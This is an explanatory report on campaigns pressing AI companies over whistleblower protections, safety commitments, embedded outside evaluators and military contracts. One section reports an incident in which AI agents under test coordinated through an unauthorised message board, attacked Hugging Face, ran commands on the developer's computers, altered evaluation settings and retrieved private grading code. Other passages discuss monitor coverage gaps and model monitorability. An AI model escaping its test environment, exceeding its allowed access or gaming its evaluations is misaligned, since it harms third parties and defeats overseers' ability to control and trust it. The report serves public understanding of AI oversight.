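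4. **No retaliation for a last resort.** The company will not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it before going public. A company could therefore reduce its risk of leaks by properly setting up the channel described in the second principle.

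Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' dealings with investors, to investigate OpenAI's agreements with departing staff, according to The Information. In their complaint, which became public in July 2024, they said OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require employees to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* records that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Unlike the June letter, the complaint brought in an official body with its own reasons to care whether employees could speak to it.

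In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Vox's stories, the open letter and the SEC complaint had all come within the previous five months, and no public evidence shows how much each influenced the decision.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

OpenAI's rivals had faced no comparable scandal, and for a year none of them followed its example. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project hosted by a German whistleblower-support group, then made a much smaller request, that the companies publish their whistleblowing policies. Its campaign began on 30 July 2025 with more than 30 backers, including Russell, Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

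The campaign's minimum demand, "Level 1", was that each company publish its policy on who may report, to whom, how the company investigates and what protection it promises. "Level 2" also required publishing results, such as the number of reports and how many people complained of retaliation. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, argues that publishing the policies would not hurt companies competitively because they contain no trade secrets, and that Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. AIWI had surveyed AI company insiders. One was uneasy about even asking how the procedures worked, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them.

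Although the cost was low, one company answered with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to tell Transformer which one because he was still trying to work with the company privately.

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published *safety framework* that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has kept private. Anthropic needed written procedures anyway, because SB 53, a law California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) may therefore be generous in crediting the company with acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. AIWI's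 campaign is a better explanation for why Anthropic made the procedures public.

OpenAI expanded its own policy on raising concerns from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. The company now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days. In cases of retaliation or harassment, it also promises to check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the file. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new text at least partly met eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI had sent the company. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them.

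OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine leading developers with a public whistleblowing policy in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published none, or only fragments. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also scored each company's protections from 0 to 10, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Some of its items correspond closely to the Right to Warn principles:

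| Principle | Item scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Anonymous reporting with two-way communication | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

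OpenAI's zero for anonymous reporting looks too low, since AIWI found an anonymous two-way channel even in the company's 2024 policy. Google DeepMind's tens may be too high, because they rest partly on what Google told the institute about a policy that outsiders cannot read.

The first principle has come closest to being generally accepted. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, a month after the letter. Meta, by contrast, used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir.

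The fourth principle remains largely unmet. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and Anthropic's policy offers no protection for going to the press. None of the policies is easy to enforce. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a contract with such a clause will usually override a policy's promises. On the four-step scale, these are written policies, one step above a statement.

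### A petition and a resignation

Six of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories withheld their names. Two years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. *AI Company Employees Petition US Government For Regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported the petition on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

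OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice-presidents at Meta and Google signed the petition, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), so their employers could hardly treat it as a revolt. OpenAI said it agreed about the possible need for pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Because the petition asked governments to act first, agreeing with it did not commit a company to anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the lab Thinking Machines, went further when he signed, asking the labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

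Still, according to a later letter by three of OpenAI's safety staff, 394 of the petition's signatories worked at the company. A chief executive who wanted to dismiss the idea of slowing down would now have to contradict several hundred of his own employees, including the head of research.

The next warning came from Jacob Coxon, who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

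Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which made his warning harder to dismiss as publicity. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that people who stayed at Anthropic, including a senior colleague, publicly agreed with him, which probably mattered more than the equity. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks added that this could happen within a few years.

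Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no urgency, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Fortune's account of the posts includes no specific demand of Anthropic, which would usually limit a campaign's effect. Altman still endorsed closer access for outside safety evaluators four days later, though his pledge had other causes too, including the Hugging Face attack.

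### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get rival companies to agree to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

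A week later, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it they responded to the company's public statements and to rumours they had heard from former colleagues. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The table also draws on the three researchers' posts on X and on OpenAI's statements to reporters.

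| Matter in dispute | OpenAI's public account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of sensitive information | All three broke clear policies, more than once | They kept to the norms of the time, while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Korbak's contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator; no details | OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason; talking to METR was his job |
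| Balesni's contact with safety groups | No details | OpenAI told him he spoke to them too much; he removed sensitive details, consulted his managers and never shared intellectual property |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No details | She had it for recruiting and asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| A leak to The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model | No details | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work |
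| A shared board-level memo | No details | OpenAI never raised it with them; they believe the rumour rests on a mistake |
| Motive | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests |

OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. The company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it. Korbak's account, that OpenAI gave METR as the reason, is at least consistent with the second statement.

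The researchers' account also has a weak point. If OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, Korbak could have broken one while acting in good faith. Wang says she opened the email, so the two sides may disagree only about whether it was an accident and whose fault it was that she still had access.

Public evidence is not enough to settle most of this. Doing so would require the messages sent to METR, the policies in force on the day of each message, Wang's request to the IT department and the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI holds nearly all of these and has published none. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, and METR declined to comment.

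Even those documents might not reveal the motive, because a company can find a real violation and punish it only because the employee was a nuisance. To rule that out, one would need to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done the same things. The same problem had come up in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

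OpenAI's position was more awkward because, two days before the dismissals, its president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) took this as proof that voluntary promises let a company share only what it likes. It is also reasonable to argue that a company with dangerous technology has to control who shares what with outsiders, and that an evaluator's access does not entitle every employee to decide what the evaluator sees.

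The three researchers asked OpenAI to honour its promise of continuing access for outside evaluators, to stop making models less monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with all three requests. This verbal concession was easy to make because it let OpenAI endorse the demands while rejecting the people who made them.

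### Why staff have leverage, and what limits it

AI companies depend on a small number of people who are hard to replace. The clearest demonstration came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The fired researchers ended their letter with a slogan from that week, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But staff that week were supporting a chief executive whose return also protected the value of their shares, not making a demand about safety policy. Employees have not yet made a similar threat to leave over a safety demand, and the July petition did not include one.

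Staff also know things that outsiders can't find out. Korbak had helped trace why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, which few people outside the company could have done. Such knowledge gives even a single resignation some weight, and firing people does not easily keep it inside the company. Less than two months after OpenAI fired the three researchers, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Employees whom dismissals frighten out of speaking under their own names may talk to reporters anonymously instead, which is worse for the company and gives the public less to check.

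Kokotajlo and Coxon were more believable because they had put money at risk, but equity also gives their colleagues a strong reason to stay quiet. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back vested shares, but employees it dismisses still lose their unvested equity, and Transformer notes that these future payouts can be lucrative.

The law gives whistleblowers only partial protection. SB 53 protects certain employees in California who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not cover many lesser concerns or anything said to a journalist. In federal securities cases, the Supreme Court has ruled that the main anti-retaliation rule does not protect people who report only inside their company, so the internal channels that companies prefer can be riskier. AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers make up over 90 per cent of corporate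 retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is partly because many people report to their employer first, as about three-quarters of those who later won SEC awards did, and partly because employers find it harder to punish someone whose report they never saw.

Automation may weaken employees' letters, resignations and warnings. The July petition was about AI systems taking over AI research, and with each task they take over, the company has less need of its researchers' goodwill. Fewer people would also see problems firsthand and be able to warn others. Safety staff might keep their bargaining power longest, if companies still want human judgement on whether a model is fit to release, but they are a small part of the workforce and OpenAI has shown that it will fire them. Employees who want binding commitments on outside access or monitoring therefore have reason to press for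 them soon, while their leaving would still slow the company down.

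## Pressure on companies to keep and strengthen safety commitments

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired wanted the company to honour a promise it had already made. Outside groups often press AI companies to keep their promises too. Since 2024 the leading AI developers have published detailed safety commitments. Campaigners compare these commitments with what the companies do, publicise the gaps and ask for stronger ones.

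### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The signatories agreed to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing the risks.

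Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2025) cited its December 2023 Preparedness Framework when it reported on its progress before the Paris summit. Under most frameworks, the company adds safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

These commitments were voluntary, and breaking them carried no penalty. They still help campaigners, because a company cannot easily call it unreasonable to ask that it keep its own promise. The argument is then mostly about whether the company did what it said. Meeting the demand should also be fairly easy, since the company presumably thought it could keep the promise when it made it. The drawback for campaigners is that the company chose the wording and can usually change it.

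### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on significant new models. Members of the public were already using the model, but a Google product head told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and so had not yet published a *model card*, the document in which developers describe a model's testing and limits.

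Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Several outside experts found that it had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its promises. Google published a fuller version on 28 April.

PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until it is safe to continue, built a campaign around the delay. On 30 June about 60 of its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company. In late August PauseAI published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to:

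- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

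Google could reasonably argue that it had kept to the letter of the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for publishing a model's test results and does not define deployment. It had a weaker case that it had kept to the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is much less useful once millions of people may already be using the model. PauseAI's first two requests would have removed the ambiguity in the text, so they were better than a general demand for more openness.

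Google did not publicly accept any of the three. But it published a model card at the launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and named several outside testers. PauseAI may have contributed to this, but new rules explain it at least as well. Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, and California's SB 53, which was about to take effect, requires large developers to publish a safety report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Google also had little at stake, like the invented firm Dogwood, so it may have just done what was becoming customary.

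### Watchdogs and scorecards

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that helped produce the OpenAI Files, monitors many companies. Its Seoul tracker recorded which signatories had published a safety framework and how well each framework met the commitments. A second tracker, AI Safety Watchtower, checks companies' published policies for changes, including unannounced ones.

Publicly pointing out lapses has produced a few small results. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section on its progress. xAI published only a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a final one within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the framework in August.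 Correcting a web page takes little effort, so slight embarrassment can be enough to prompt it. xAI's delay suggests that embarrassment works slowly, if at all, on a company that does not mind looking careless.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than in July. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

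The companies' answers to the institute's survey can be as useful to campaigners as the grades. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Campaigners can hold a company to a public claim like this when its next model comes out.

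California's SB 53 has made some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and the fine can reach $1 million per violation.

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "High" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own for long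 periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the dispute shows that SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague safety rules, because it makes them follow whatever rules they write. The maximum fine is also tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, so the main threat is an official finding that it broke its own rules.

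### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made one of the strongest promises in the industry, that it would not train a more dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. It dropped this promise when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now says it will delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on.

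Kaplan's argument has some force, because a careful company that pauses may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth little if it doesn't hold when pausing is expensive. As competition tightened, keeping the promise would have cost Anthropic more, while critics could still do little to hurt its business. They objected publicly, but Anthropic was free to rewrite the policy containing the promise, and they had no power to stop it.

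In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular *Risk Reports* on the dangers of its models, with outside review in some cases. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic thus made it easier for outsiders to see when a model might be dangerous, but promised less about what it would do in that case.

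### Hunger strikes and marches

Other campaigners asked for new promises. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers also stopped. In March 2026 about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that each chief executive commit to pausing if the others did.

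Executives have offered little more than sympathy for a *conditional pause*, even though it should be easy to promise because it takes effect only once every rival has agreed to it. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said, "I think so." In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that Altman endorsed "pacing" rather than stopping. Pacing is vaguer than a pause, so it is harder to tell whether a company is doing it.

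### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate them. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation the following month. They appear to have mainly been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

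The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors with continuing access inside an AI company. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers cannot judge these from the model alone. Apollo, a nonprofit-turned-company that tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is still good.

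### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts Amodei's two main reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do.

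Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

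Altman promised the same kind of access that day. By the following week Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also backed the idea.

Several pressures coincided that week. Coxon's resignation four days earlier had alarmed the public and Congress. Lawmakers were considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers' models. OpenAI endorsed parts of it on 15 September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Competition probably mattered too, because OpenAI would have looked worse for refusing access once Anthropic had promised it, especially as OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

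Amodei's motives were also mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would benefit Anthropic as the leader, which is a reason to want someone else to set the terms but does not make outside access a bad idea.

### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing and watchdog groups, tried to set those terms six days after the pledges. Its members include METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo. They set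 five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. **Several views.** Each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak freely to the board. The company can redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
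4. **No retaliation.** The company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding has to survive such conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see and use what the company's own senior risk staff can, and can talk to relevant employees one to one.

The pledges came first, so the Forum could not claim credit for them. It aimed to stop the companies from deciding alone what "employee-like" meant. It had unusual leverage because a company that wants a trustworthy outside verdict needs evaluators with good reputations, and many leaders of evaluation groups had signed and could have refused to work on worse terms.

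In late September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was more formal than Amodei's and Altman's earlier statements but weaker, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it the access an employee has.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day as the Forum's letter, Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. But Accenture had been selling services built on Anthropic's models since at least 2025, so it is hard to see how it could meet the Forum's first condition. Anthropic is also paying for the work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that the company itself said pooled or government funding would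 be better.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what the Forum wanted. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

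The first major test of those terms came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to list, in general terms, the important evidence it had to leave out.

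Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. As a result, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR at least showed that it was willing to disagree with its host by publishing, on the same day, its view that Anthropic might have crossed the early-warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that trust in METR as a check on Anthropic would be misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, which no bank can do to its regulator.

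Working inside the company could make those ties closer. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview with Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, shared that worry but said auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points seem right, but the access auditors need could also increase the risk of capture. Employing several evaluators and rotating their staff would reduce that risk while still letting them question the people they need to.

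### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's terms for outside testers were much more restrictive at first. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from the contracts. Testers had to submit their research to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it, and the contract terms were also confidential.

On 22 September 2026, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. It wanted them to examine its *safety cases*, structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. The assessors could challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but the company would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. About a week later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

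OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR chooses what to investigate.
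- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than evaluation. He welcomed the programme as a whole but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which they probably do.

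The table compares the pledges with the Forum's conditions and with what each company has delivered. OpenAI's terms vary between assessors.

| | Pledges, 12 September | Forum's conditions, 18 September | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's pilots, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to staff | "Employee-like" | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Comparable to an employee's, by Anthropic's description | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
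| Internal messages | Not mentioned separately | The same systems and data as senior risk staff | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no public detail on messages | No access to internal Slack |
| Scope | Amodei: safety practices, incidents, models and training, with no end date | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment and safeguards | Risk assessments, including of AI-assisted research | Specific projects, some lasting six weeks or four months |
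| Redaction | Amodei: security, legal and proprietary material, but never just because a finding is unfavourable | Time-limited, and only for critical interests | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential or non-public information; for Apollo, never just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Amodei: yes | Yes, with full editorial control | Yes, with no veto | Yes, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

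The limits on talking to staff may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

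The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also fits poorly with the companies' reason for making these pledges. Apollo argued for embedding because serious problems can arise long before a model's release. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not learn what it finds about that model. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release under OpenAI's 2025 settlement with California.

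OpenAI defends the programme as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* partly supports this defence. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it has agreed with OpenAI to attempt a broader assessment in early 2027.

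Starting small is sensible when a company is letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets. Outside scrutiny has already changed what OpenAI does. In a three-week exercise that METR described in October, two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The new agreements also give outsiders considerably more freedom to publish and to reveal the agreements' terms than OpenAI's contracts did a year earlier.

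Still, no standards stopped Altman from promising employee-like access in September, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it within five weeks. The evaluators also gave up some leverage. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter calling for the same access as senior staff, but eight weeks later Transluce accepted much less. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, or that the work would go to a less independent group if it refused.

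In exchange, Transluce secured the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Campaigners can use that record to judge whether the "first phase" leads to a second. If OpenAI refuses the same requests in 2027, it will find it much harder to blame the lack of standards.

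## Campaigns against military and surveillance contracts

Some campaigns focus on who buys AI companies' models, especially armed forces and intelligence agencies. Employees have led most of these campaigns, at some risk to their jobs.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In April 2018, Google employees who objected to Project Maven demanded that the company cancel its work on the Pentagon's drone footage, and adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They warned that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

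Google replied that the contract was only a test. Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees then resigned, some over the ethics of the work and some over how little management had told them. The letter eventually had about 4,000 signatures, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) said the company hoped to prevent a rebellion. It is therefore fairly clear that employee pressure led to the concession, though Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired.

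A week later Google answered the second demand with a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. These promises were much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the employees wanted. Google could have argued, somewhat implausibly, that even Maven complied, because software that picks out objects in drone footage is not itself a weapon.

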